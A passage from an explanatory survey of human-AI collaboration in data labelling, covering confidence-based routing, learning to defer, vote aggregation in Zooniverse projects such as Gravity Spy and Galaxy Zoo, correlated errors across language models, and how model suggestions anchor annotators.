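*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of measuring the confidence of gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT then available. The first was to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each answer. The second was to phrase the same question in seven ways, for instance as an instruction, a true-or-false question or a multiple-choice question, and calculate the entropy of the answers. The entropy is 0 when all seven answers are the same and 0.68 when they split four to three. ChatGPT labelled the items with the lowest entropy, using the majority answer for each, and people labelled the rest.

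Entropy was a much better guide to label quality than ChatGPT's stated confidence. On all six datasets, ChatGPT's agreement with the human reference labels fell as entropy rose. On a set of news stories, 94.3% of the confidence scores were between 0.8 and 1, so they hardly separated good labels from bad ones. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, labels with higher stated confidence were more often wrong. Choosing items by uncertainty rather than at random improved a classifier trained on the resulting labels by up to 21%.

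Asking the model the same question in seven ways catches answers that depend on the wording. If the model calls a marten a polecat all seven times, the entropy of its answers is zero and the mistake becomes the final label.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence also ignores how good the person is. In an example from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it. The model should then make the decision despite its low confidence. Their method, learning to defer, trains a model to give two outputs for each item: a label and a decision on whether to pass the item to a person. Training minimises the loss of the whole system,

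Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + γ)],

where s is 1 if the model passes the item on and γ is the price of asking. If the person's loss is the same on every item, this reduces to the older approach in which a model declines to answer at a fixed penalty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count each wrong label as a loss of 1. The best policy without a price for asking is then to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. A price c(x), expressed as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, brings back the 15-point rule. Software can't easily minimise a count of mistakes directly, so they treat "ask" as one more class alongside the species and minimise

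−log q(y | x) − 1[m = y] × log q(ask | x),

where q is the model's probability, y the reference label and m the person's label. The bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. When the person was wrong, only the first term remains and the model trains on the item as usual. When the person was right, a higher probability for "ask" also lowers the loss. They prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this formula leads to the best policy.

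Training a model to label items and to decide which ones to send to a person, both at once, lets a small model concentrate on the items that people get wrong. It also needs less data than training one network to label items and another to predict whether the person will be right. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of ten categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two separate networks.

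A more realistic test used real crowdworkers' labels for small photos of animals and vehicles. An annotator simulated from those labels was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training sent this annotator 48% of the photos and reached a combined accuracy of 96.3%. Separately trained networks sent only 21% and reached 95.1%. Joint training therefore gained 1.2 points of accuracy, or about four fewer mistakes per 100 extra human labels. At $0.30 a label, that would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost about $7 or more. The training did not account for the cost of human labels.

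Later work has mostly extended the mathematics. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), researchers have adapted the method to several experts with different skills, to numerical predictions and to a whole population of annotators. The paper also points out that minimising several of the earlier formulas may not find a model that routes and labels every item perfectly, even if the available models include one.

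The wildlife group's main obstacle is getting the right data. Learning to defer requires enough photos with both a reference label and an ordinary volunteer's label to show where volunteers make mistakes.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

Another option is to train or prompt a second model to spot the first one's errors. SANT, the system in *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024), trains a small network on earlier rounds of human labels to predict whether the main model will mislabel an item. The network's inputs include the main model's output and how uncertain that model is about similar items. SANT multiplies the predicted chance of error by an active-learning score for how useful the label would be for training the main model, and sends people the items with the highest product.

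This allows a comparison of the two reasons for asking a person. In one test, which involved filling in missing relations in a database of word meanings, people labelled half of the items. The model's accuracy on the other half was 55.9% when the researchers chose items at random, 65.4% with active learning alone, 71.6% with error prediction alone and 71.8% with both. Error prediction helped because it left the model with easier items. It had no consistent advantage in training a better model. With only 10% or 20% of the budget, SANT did no better than active learning, probably because it had too few examples of mistakes to predict new ones.

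Language models can do this checking without special training. In 2024, Wang, Kim and colleagues proposed a system in which a verifier scores a language model's labels and people redo those with low scores. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to images. GPT-4o labelled each item, and a second model estimated the probability that the label was wrong. People then corrected the most suspect labels.

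The researchers tested the approach on six sets of images, texts and questions about medical scans. Models trained only on GPT-4o's labels were 2.9 to 10.2 points less accurate than models trained on human labels. When people corrected the labels on 10% to 34% of the items, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 3.3 points. The researchers set the number of corrections equal to the number of mistakes GPT-4o made. A group with unlabelled data would have to estimate that number from a sample.

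The best verifier was usually a different model from the labeller, although GPT-4o was fairly good at checking its own labels. A second model is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Having verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a probability improved the efficiency score by up to 22%. Lin and colleagues suggest testing the available models on a small set of human labels, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the verifier.

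Predicting the size of an error also works for measurements. In *Uncertainty-Guided Expert-AI Collaboration for Efficient Soil Horizon Annotation*, Chiaburu, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a model mark the boundaries between layers in photos of soil. Correcting the boundaries that an extra network predicted to be furthest off improved the results much more than correcting random ones. Choosing boundaries by dropout, which the 2020 version of cooperative learning used to measure confidence, was no better than choosing at random. For naming the layers, ordinary entropy worked as well as the newer method.

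### Routing in several rounds

*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can reassign items among people and models over several rounds. A language model first labels everything. The system then trains small models on those labels and uses them to try to filter out the errors. After each round, a scheduling program, itself a language model, uses every labeller's past accuracy and cost to decide which should handle the unresolved items next. People receive low-confidence items that differ from one another. An item is finished when the combined evidence gives a confidence of 0.99.

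The table compares accuracy across six tasks. Every method except GPT-4o mini on its own used 5% human labels for film genres and Covid-19 diagnosis, and 15% for the other four tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o mini alone | CoAnnotating | Better of two active-learning methods | CrowdAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster posts: informative or not | 75.7% | 82.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| Disaster posts: type of need | 69.2% | 83.6% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
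| Disaster posts: severity of damage | 55.8% | 59.5% | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| Film genres | 79.9% | 84.7% | 68.1% | 85.7% |
| Covid-19 diagnosis | 66.6% | 68.6% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Whether a text follows from an image and caption | 67.0% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 88.5% |

CrowdAgent came first on every task, but its lead over the next best method was sometimes less than a point. Part of the advantage comes from having several kinds of model. On Covid-19 diagnosis, CoAnnotating left 95% of the items to a language model that was bad at the task, and no routing rule could have made up for that with people labelling only the other 5%.

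One task, sorting disaster posts by type of need, shows how well routing can work. The whole job cost $12.43, of which $8.10 went to people. In each of three rounds, people labelled 5% of the items and overall accuracy rose by 2.7 to 2.9 points. If the improvement came entirely from those items, human labels were 54 to 59 points more accurate on them than the labels they replaced, far above the 15-point threshold. Three further rounds with large models, run after people had joined in, cost $3.34 and added only 0.6 points. These rounds cost more than five times as much per point gained as the human ones.

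### When people find the same items hard

The gain from asking volunteers depends on their accuracy on the items they are sent, which may be lower than their accuracy overall. If the model is right on 70% of a blurred batch of photos and volunteers are right on 80% of it, asking them gains ten points, and the group should keep the model's labels. Using the volunteers' 95% accuracy on all photos would put the gain at 25 points. Chiaburu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less accurate on the items that a model found difficult. Most tests of routing overlook this. The studies of SANT, GPT-4o's labels and soil all used the dataset's reference label as the person's answer, so their simulated people never made a mistake. Routing by confidence did beat both people and AI in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind.

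Hard items also take people longer to label. SANT assumes the same price for every human label, but if a blurred photo takes a minute instead of 20 seconds, the price rises from $0.30 to $0.90 and the required gain rises from 15 points to 45.

A person's skill also changes over time. Volunteers improve with practice and make more mistakes when tired, but Madras and colleagues treat the person as a fixed "black box". Routing also changes which items people see. Someone who used to label mostly badgers may now get only possible martens, so their old accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will do. CrowdAgent hides items with known answers among the others to keep its estimates up to date. In the wildlife project, those items would have to include blurred martens, because accuracy on clear badgers would be misleading.

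A routing rule can improve average accuracy while making the labels worse for one group of items. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets that a classifier had to sort into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when they were in African-American English, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was only 3 points. Yet when confidence scores decided whether the classifier or the moderator labelled each tweet, the gap rose to 44.9 points. With a moderator who made more mistakes on tweets outside that dialect, it was 15.1 points. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap. The error rates of the person and the model are therefore not enough to predict the combined error rate for a group, so the wildlife project should check the final labels for each species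 separately.

### Preference labels for language models

Developers train chatbots partly on preference labels, each of which records the better of two answers to a prompt. They often use these labels to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during later training. In AI feedback, a language model rather than a person picks the better answer.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one, including the conversation itself, one to two cents. If a wrong label costs $2, a person would have to be about 65 percentage points more accurate than the AI to be worth asking. With a more plausible gain of ten points, a wrong label would have to cost about $13 to justify asking a person.

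It is also harder to tell which label is right. When two of the researchers compared the same 50 pairs of answers, they agreed on 80% of the pairs in a helpfulness test and 60% in a summarisation test. An AI judge agreed with each of them on 66% to 78% of the pairs. At these rates of agreement, replacing the AI's choice with one person's gains little on a typical pair, so routing has to find the unusual pairs where the replacement makes a difference.

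Simply mixing human and synthetic data doesn't help. With $13,000 to spend, Banerjee and colleagues put 95% to 99% of it into human examples and the rest into synthetic ones. On average, the mixtures did not beat the better single source for any model or task. One summarising model won 52% to 56% of its comparisons after training on a mixture, 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after training on synthetic data alone. An AI judge decided the comparisons and may have favoured the synthetic data. The human and synthetic examples also covered different conversations, so the experiment did not test how to choose between a person and a model for each item.

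Miranda, Wang and colleagues did test it in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025). Their system predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on a particular mix of human and AI labels, then chooses the mix with the best predicted performance. Unlike the cost rule, which values each label separately, it evaluates a set of labels by the model they produce. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels for every pair. It uses a reward model's scores to find labels that are probably wrong, has people correct those, and repeats the process.

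A more recent method deals with disagreement by predicting what each person prefers instead of looking for one right answer. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, have a small language model estimate p, the probability that a given person prefers the first answer. Three stronger models make the same estimate, and μ is their average. The expected error of the small model's label is then

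μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

If the small model outputs 0.9 and the stronger models also average 0.9, the score is 0.09. If all of them output 0.5, it is 0.25. If the small model outputs 0.9 but the stronger models average 0.3, the score is 0.57, and that pair goes to a person first. The score can catch a confident mistake that a plain confidence threshold would miss, unless the stronger models make the same mistake. The method can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, or to a group that matters most for the application.

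With human labels for 20% of the pairs, this method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels for every pair. Choosing pairs by the small model's uncertainty closed 40% to 49% of it. But the gap was small, and the method led the strongest alternative by only about half a point or less on a 100-point scale. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences assigned to fictional people. When 13 real raters judged how well the resulting answers suited those characters, they ranked the method about level with full labelling on average, although full labelling came first more often.

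Giving a chosen group extra weight greatly changed which characters received human labels. In one setting, doubling the weight of a tenth of the characters gave them more than a third of the budget. After training, however, changing the weights moved each accuracy measure by at most 0.13 points.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between having people write correct labels and having them choose between AI outputs, which gives less information.

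The more expensive labeller can also be a language model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a system in which a fast reward model scores most answers and passes uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model. The stronger model handles unfamiliar material better but costs much more to run than the reward model, though less than a person. If both models make the same mistake, there is no person in the process to correct the label.

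## Combining the votes of people and models

Routing leaves each photo to one labeller, whose answer is final. The wildlife group could instead collect several labels for a photo and combine them. If two volunteers enter "polecat" and a third enters "pine marten", a majority vote labels the animal a polecat, but the third volunteer may be the only one who can tell the two species apart. To weight the votes, the group has to estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake.

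### Estimating how far to trust each annotator

The standard method dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene set out to combine doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that label to an item of that class. A cautious volunteer might have this one:

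| True species | Labels it "marten" | Labels it "polecat" |
|---|---|---|
| Marten | 60% | 40% |
| Polecat | 2% | 98% |

This volunteer labels four in ten martens as polecats but almost never mistakes a polecat for a marten. They are 30 times as likely to vote "marten" when the animal is a marten as when it is a polecat, so a "marten" vote is strong evidence. They are only about 2.5 times as likely to vote "polecat" when the animal is a polecat as when it is a marten.

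The probability of species j, given all the votes on a photo, is

P(j | votes) ∝ P(j) × Π P(annotator k's label | j),

where P(j) is the share of photos that show species j, and the product runs over the annotators. Suppose all three volunteers have the matrix above, and martens and polecats are equally common. With one "marten" vote and two "polecat" votes, the product is 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.096 for a marten and 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.019 for a polecat. The photo has an 83% chance of showing a marten, despite the majority for "polecat".

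The group doesn't yet know the matrices or the true species, so the method estimates them together. The software first treats the majority label on each photo as correct and uses these labels to fill in everyone's matrix. It then uses the matrices to calculate the probability of each species for each photo, and uses those probabilities to update the matrices. A photo with an 83% chance of showing a marten counts as 0.83 of a marten. The software repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

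Because the method needs no reference labels, it can't detect a mistake that most annotators share. If nearly everyone calls martens polecats, the few volunteers who label them correctly will be rated unreliable. The method also assumes that, for a given true species, annotators make mistakes independently, which is false when a blurred photo misleads everyone.

### Adding the model

The wildlife group can treat its model as one more voter, with its own confusion matrix. The matrix will account for frequent errors such as labelling martens as polecats, but it ignores how confident the model is in its label for each photo. The group can instead use the model's probabilities for a photo in place of the prior, P(j). This keeps the information about each photo, but the probabilities need to be well calibrated. Doing both would count the same evidence twice.

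Say the model gives species A a probability of 80%, and there is only one other candidate. A volunteer who is right 90% of the time on either species looks at the photo without seeing the model's answer, and also chooses A. The probability of A rises to

0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%.

Now suppose the volunteer sees "A" as a suggestion first. Because of anchoring, they accept 95% of correct suggestions but also 60% of wrong ones. If they accept this one, the probability is only

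0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 86%.

Software that counts the approval as an independent vote will record 97% confidence in both cases. That implies about three errors in every 100 approved suggestions like this one, when the true number is about 14. Five such approvals would be needed to match one independent vote for A, even if the reviewers made their mistakes independently of each other. A rejection is much more informative. It leaves a 67% chance that the model was wrong, close to the 69% from an independent vote against A.

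Reviewed suggestions therefore need a separate confusion matrix from the same person's unaided labels. The group can estimate this matrix only if the pipeline records what the person saw on the screen and enough of the photos with wrong suggestions have reference labels.

### Gravity Spy

Gravity Spy, a project on the volunteer platform Zooniverse, sorts bursts of noise, called "glitches", in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Glitches can hide or imitate a real signal. LIGO recorded about a million of them in its first observing run. *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that sorts images of glitches into 20 classes. The model was right on 97.1% of test images, but did worse on some rare classes, such as "Paired Doves", which had only 30 labelled examples.

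Each volunteer has a confusion matrix, based mainly on images that experts have already labelled. These images make up 40% of what a beginner sees, and the share falls as the beginner labels them correctly. The rest are images that the model has confidently placed in one of two distinctive classes. Volunteers see more classes as they improve, and the system promotes them to the next level once their accuracy passes a threshold for every class. Fully trained volunteers also get images on which the model has low confidence.

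Zevin and colleagues call the model's probabilities priors, but their formula adds them to the volunteers' probabilities and rescales the total, which gives the average. If the model gives 80% and the volunteers 90%, the result is 85%, whereas multiplying them as in the example above would give 97%. Averaging is more cautious because the result can never exceed the higher of the two probabilities. An image leaves the project, or "retires", when the combined probability passes the threshold for its class. It then joins the training set, and the model retrains after every 100 such images. If the votes don't settle an image's class, it moves up to more experienced volunteers and finally to LIGO's own specialists.

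The two sets of votes are not fully independent. A beginner can choose only one of two classes or "None of the Above", so the model's prediction has already narrowed the options. The system also updates volunteers' matrices using retired images, whose labels depend partly on the model and on those same volunteers' votes, so a volunteer who shares the model's mistakes will look more reliable than they are.

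Weighting votes differently cannot add a class that is missing from the list. Volunteers found one such class of glitch, "Paired Doves", during early tests with more than 1,400 people. The discovery mattered because these glitches resemble the signal from two objects spiralling into each other.

### Galaxy Zoo Express

In Galaxy Zoo, the oldest project on Zooniverse, volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies. Its second edition collected a median of 44 classifications per galaxy, however easy the galaxy was to classify. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) replayed those votes in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* to see how many the project had needed. They looked only at the first question, whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc.

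Galaxy Zoo Express estimates a 2×2 confusion matrix for each volunteer from 3,496 galaxies that professional astronomers had labelled. It initially assumes that each volunteer is right 50% of the time for both classes, so their votes have no effect until they have labelled one of these galaxies. Every galaxy starts with a 50% probability of being "featured", and each vote moves that probability up or down. The system stops collecting votes on a galaxy and labels it "featured" when the probability rises above 99%, or "not featured" when it falls below 0.4%. Most galaxies needed between 6 and 15 votes, with a median of 9. In a simulation where every volunteer had the same average matrix, the median was 30.

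The system then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the retired galaxies. The model used five measurements of each galaxy's shape and light instead of its picture. Training began on day 8. By day 12 the model had more than 40,000 examples and its accuracy had levelled off, so the system let it retire any galaxy for which it gave either answer a probability of at least 90%.

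| | Days of votes | Galaxies retired | Votes used | Votes per galaxy | Agreement with original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 430 | 285,962 | 14,144,142 | 49 | – |
| Weighted votes | 92 | 226,124 | 2,298,772 | 10 | 95.7% |
| Weighted votes and model | 32 | 210,803 | 936,887 | 4 | 93.1% |

The model retired about 98,000 galaxies and the volunteers about 112,000. The model retired most of its share soon after it started, and volunteers handled much of what remained. The original method needed 35 votes per galaxy for similar reliability, so the same 936,887 votes would have covered only 26,768 galaxies, about an eighth as many. But the original project also asked volunteers many further questions about each galaxy, so the comparison holds only for the first question.

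The reference labels were the majority votes of the original volunteers, so some of the apparent errors may have been improvements. The model labelled 7,060 galaxies "featured" that the volunteers had called smooth. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that most had features, typically a disc without spiral arms or a strong bar. The check was not blind, because they knew which label the model had given, but it suggests that the model's measurements picked up something that volunteers tended to overlook. A model's vote is most useful in such cases.

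Camera CATalogue, a Zooniverse project that identifies animals in photos from motion-triggered cameras, used a simpler rule. It had required five volunteers per image, but began to accept an image as finished if the first two agreed with the model's species. Fortson, Wright and colleagues (2018) report in *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* that this reduced human effort by 43% with no loss of overall accuracy. In the wildlife project, this rule would finish the badger photos quickly, but two volunteers who confuse martens with polecats could confirm the same mistake by the model.

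### Zooniverse in 2025 and 2026

Zooniverse passed one billion volunteer classifications in June 2026, according to the University of Minnesota (2026). About a third of its active projects now use machine learning, as Zooniverse's *AI Ethics* explains. Some use a model to remove blank images before volunteers start. In others, volunteers correct a model's labels, handle the images it can't, or train it to take over the task.

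Galaxy Zoo's current model, Zoobot, learned from volunteers' votes in earlier editions. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team used it alongside volunteers on 47,347 images from a deep survey of the sky. At least 40 volunteers labelled each of the first 16,671 images, and the team used their votes to adapt Zoobot. For the rest, Zoobot predicted how volunteers would vote. The team withdrew an image from volunteers early if Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of them would choose "features or disk". The team retrained Zoobot every week and ran it again on the unfinished images, so a withdrawn image could return to volunteers.

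Zoobot retired 77.8% of the second batch early, after an average of six votes, and retired 528 images without any. The whole batch averaged 14 votes per image instead of 40. Because Zoobot predicts volunteers' votes, the threshold guards against losing galaxies that volunteers would call featured, but not faint discs that most of them would miss.

Pearson and colleagues chose not to weight the volunteers, because the usual formula would have reduced the weight of votes from only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers. In earlier editions, weighting mainly removed people who repeatedly clicked "star or artifact", which took them straight to the next picture. In this edition that answer led to more questions, and the behaviour disappeared. Weighting also matters less with 40 votes per image than with the nine that Galaxy Zoo Express typically used, because individual mistakes tend to average out over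 more votes.

For the Euclid space telescope, the volunteers' main job is to train the model. In August 2024, 9,976 volunteers classified more than 380,000 galaxies (Roberts, 2025, *Galaxy Zoo featured in first Euclid data release!*). Each galaxy went to five people instead of the usual 40, because fewer votes per galaxy let volunteers cover a wider range of galaxies, which is better for training even though each label is noisier (*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, 2025). The telescope should eventually show detailed shapes for about 100 million galaxies, of which people could label at most a few percent. In the published catalogue (*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, 2026), all the measurements for 378,000 galaxies come from the model, so a volunteer's vote on a galaxy now affects its entry only through training.

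Other projects still rely on people for rare and complicated cases. *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (Vardoulaki, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sends volunteers the radio sources with the most complex images and leaves simple ones to software. It measures complexity by how poorly an image compresses, so a model that is wrongly confident about a difficult image can't stop volunteers from seeing it. Space Warps (2026), which looks for gravitational lenses (galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them), retrained its models on lenses that models and volunteers had found in an earlier search. One of the retrained models then found candidates that the first search had missed.

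Zooniverse tells volunteers not to use outside tools such as ChatGPT unless a project allows it, because researchers want human input. The rule also helps keep votes independent. If five volunteers asked the same chatbot about a galaxy, the project would count one opinion five times. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) describes a survey in which few volunteers reported using such tools. The respondents' main concern about AI on the platform was its effect on data quality.

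### When several models agree

A group that can't find five volunteers per photo could use five language models instead. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had six models label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for features such as hate speech and satire, and took the majority vote of the best three. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the best combinations of models averaged 0.70 and the best sets of human labels averaged 0.62. The models were more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because models that make the same mistake also agree with each other.

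Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so using the best models available is a poor way to get independent votes. A model used as a judge also overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their errors as correct when it made the same ones.

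Shared errors make a unanimous vote less reliable. Suppose three models each choose between two species and are right on 80 of 100 photos. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 98% of the time. But if all three are wrong on the same 12 photos, and each makes eight more errors that the others don't, they agree on 76 photos and are right on 64 of those, or 84%, which is hardly better than one model alone. The Dawid–Skene method would not solve the problem, because it treats the agreement as evidence that all three are reliable. With enough similar models in the pool, it may rate the people who disagree with them as less reliable.

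Even a large panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote. Weighting the models by accuracy could help, but measuring their accuracy requires reference labels.

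### The Double Triangle scheme

Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that a person should check an item. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used it in transcribing French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list each doctor's name, address and consulting hours. Two models from different companies read each page. If they agree on a field, such as an address, the system accepts their reading. Otherwise, a person compares both readings with the page and decides. A second pair of models and another person do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

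Yi measured accuracy on one page with 380 fields, against a transcription that two people had made without a model's help. Individual models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of the words wrong. After the first round of human decisions, the error rate was 3.0% for one pair and 0.8% for the other, and after the final review it was 0.3%. The first two people corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the reviewer corrected 16. One of the first two had accidentally left a whole entry blank, the kind of mistake the final review is meant to catch.

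The scheme assumes that the models' errors are independent, but models from different companies, and the people who check them, all read the same faint print. Yi's formula multiplies the error rates of all four models and gives at most one wrong field in about 27,000, but the test page had two wrong fields in 380. One was the surname "Taibout", which a hyphen at a line break made look like "Taitbout". Both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout", so nobody checked it. The second pair produced "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the person chose the first. The two pairs' results then matched, so the error passed the final comparison. Yi argues that showing people two conflicting readings reduces anchoring, but here both readings were wrong.

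Yi then ran the scheme on a larger sample and kept 60 of 210 columns of text, discarding those where the models disagreed too much. Across the 13,595 fields in the remaining columns, the two pairs agreed on 87.6% and 85.6% of their readings. To look for errors that the models shared, a person checked one randomly chosen accepted field per column and found no mistakes. If 2% of the accepted fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about 30% of the time.

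## How model suggestions change what annotators do

Yi's annotators saw two models' readings when they settled a disputed field. Labelling tools more often show a single suggestion, and the wildlife group could display one in several ways. Suppose the model has labelled a pine marten "polecat" and a volunteer has to decide on the label.

| Design | What the volunteer sees | What it takes to record "pine marten" |
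|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | The photo and a list of species | Select it |
| Text suggestion | "Suggested: polecat" under the photo | Select it |
| Pre-filled answer | "Polecat" already selected in the list | Change the selection |
| Draft to edit | A box around the animal, tagged "polecat" | Change the tag and, if necessary, move the box |
| Uncertainty cue | The same draft, with a red border because the model is unsure | Change the tag and, if necessary, move the box |
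| Two conflicting suggestions | "Polecat" and "pine marten", from different models | Pick one of the two |
| Suggestion after the answer | Nothing from the model until the volunteer has chosen | Select it, and keep it when "polecat" appears |

With a text suggestion, the volunteer has to select a species whether or not they agree, so agreeing is no easier than disagreeing. Agreeing with a pre-filled answer or a draft takes no effort, so a tired volunteer may leave "polecat" in place both because the model suggested it and because changing it takes work.

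### When suggestions make labels more accurate

Take the volunteer from the voting example, who is right on 90% of photos alone but accepts 95% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. If there are only two candidate species and the model is right on a share p of the photos, the volunteer's accuracy with suggestions is

0.95p + 0.40(1 − p),

because rejecting a wrong suggestion leaves only the right answer. With a model that is right on 80% of photos, the volunteer's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. With a model that is right on 97%, it rises to 93%, although the group would then do better to use the model's labels as they stand. The break-even point is about 91%. The same volunteer, with the same habits, can gain from suggestions on clear photos of badgers and lose from them on blurred photos of martens.

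For numerical answers, researchers often measure anchoring by the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (suggestion − first answer).

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe a weight of 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is independent of the person's own estimate. They cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice.

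In one study, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI estimates on the screen. The experts did better overall with the AI, and its estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. No one repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between sittings.

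### Themes in community conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested model suggestions on a task where several answers can be reasonable. They mainly used 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators read each quote and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". The 410 annotators were all crowdworkers, and each saw only one version of the screen. Five people labelled each quote in every version.

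The control version showed no suggestions. In the other versions, GPT-4 had already picked themes for every quote. The screen showed its choices as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlights on the answer options. The researchers also ran the plain text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, which had their own list of 41 themes.

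The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes the five annotators also gave, depending on how many of them had to agree.

| Votes needed | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions, across the three formats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted answers produced the 38%, so a stronger display had a stronger effect. But even a line of plain text doubled the overlap at three votes, and telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

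Majority voting can magnify a change in individual answers. If each of five people independently ticks a theme with a probability of 0.3, at least three of them tick it 16% of the time. If a suggestion raises the probability to 0.6, at least three tick it 68% of the time. This may explain why "Basing decisions on data", one of three themes for people's personal reasons for getting vaccinated, went from 4 occurrences in the 200 quotes to 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's text suggestions. The theme moved from the rarest of the three to a tie for second place. A health department could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

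GPT-4's own labels were identical throughout, but its score depended on which human labels served as the reference. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. GPT-4 averaged .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. Llama's average rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison. GPT-4's largest rise was on "Health Education & Support", from .20 to .76. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 already matched the unaided annotators well, its score stayed at .81. Any evaluation that uses reviewed suggestions as its reference labels could inflate the model's scores in the same way.

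Annotators took longer when they had suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per New York quote without suggestions, 66 with highlighted answers, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's text suggestions and 91 with Llama's. In Boston, the average rose from 72 seconds to 84. However, the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for every quote, which may explain some or all of the difference.

Annotators who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and thought they understood the community better. They did about as well as unaided annotators on test questions that checked their understanding of the task. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly all unaided annotators agreed, so the test could easily miss annotators relying too much on suggestions when quotes were ambiguous.

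### Experts and students

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may follow suggestions more readily than specialists do. But in *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had already found a large shift among four experts in international policy. The experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India by listing topics and then assigning them to paragraphs.

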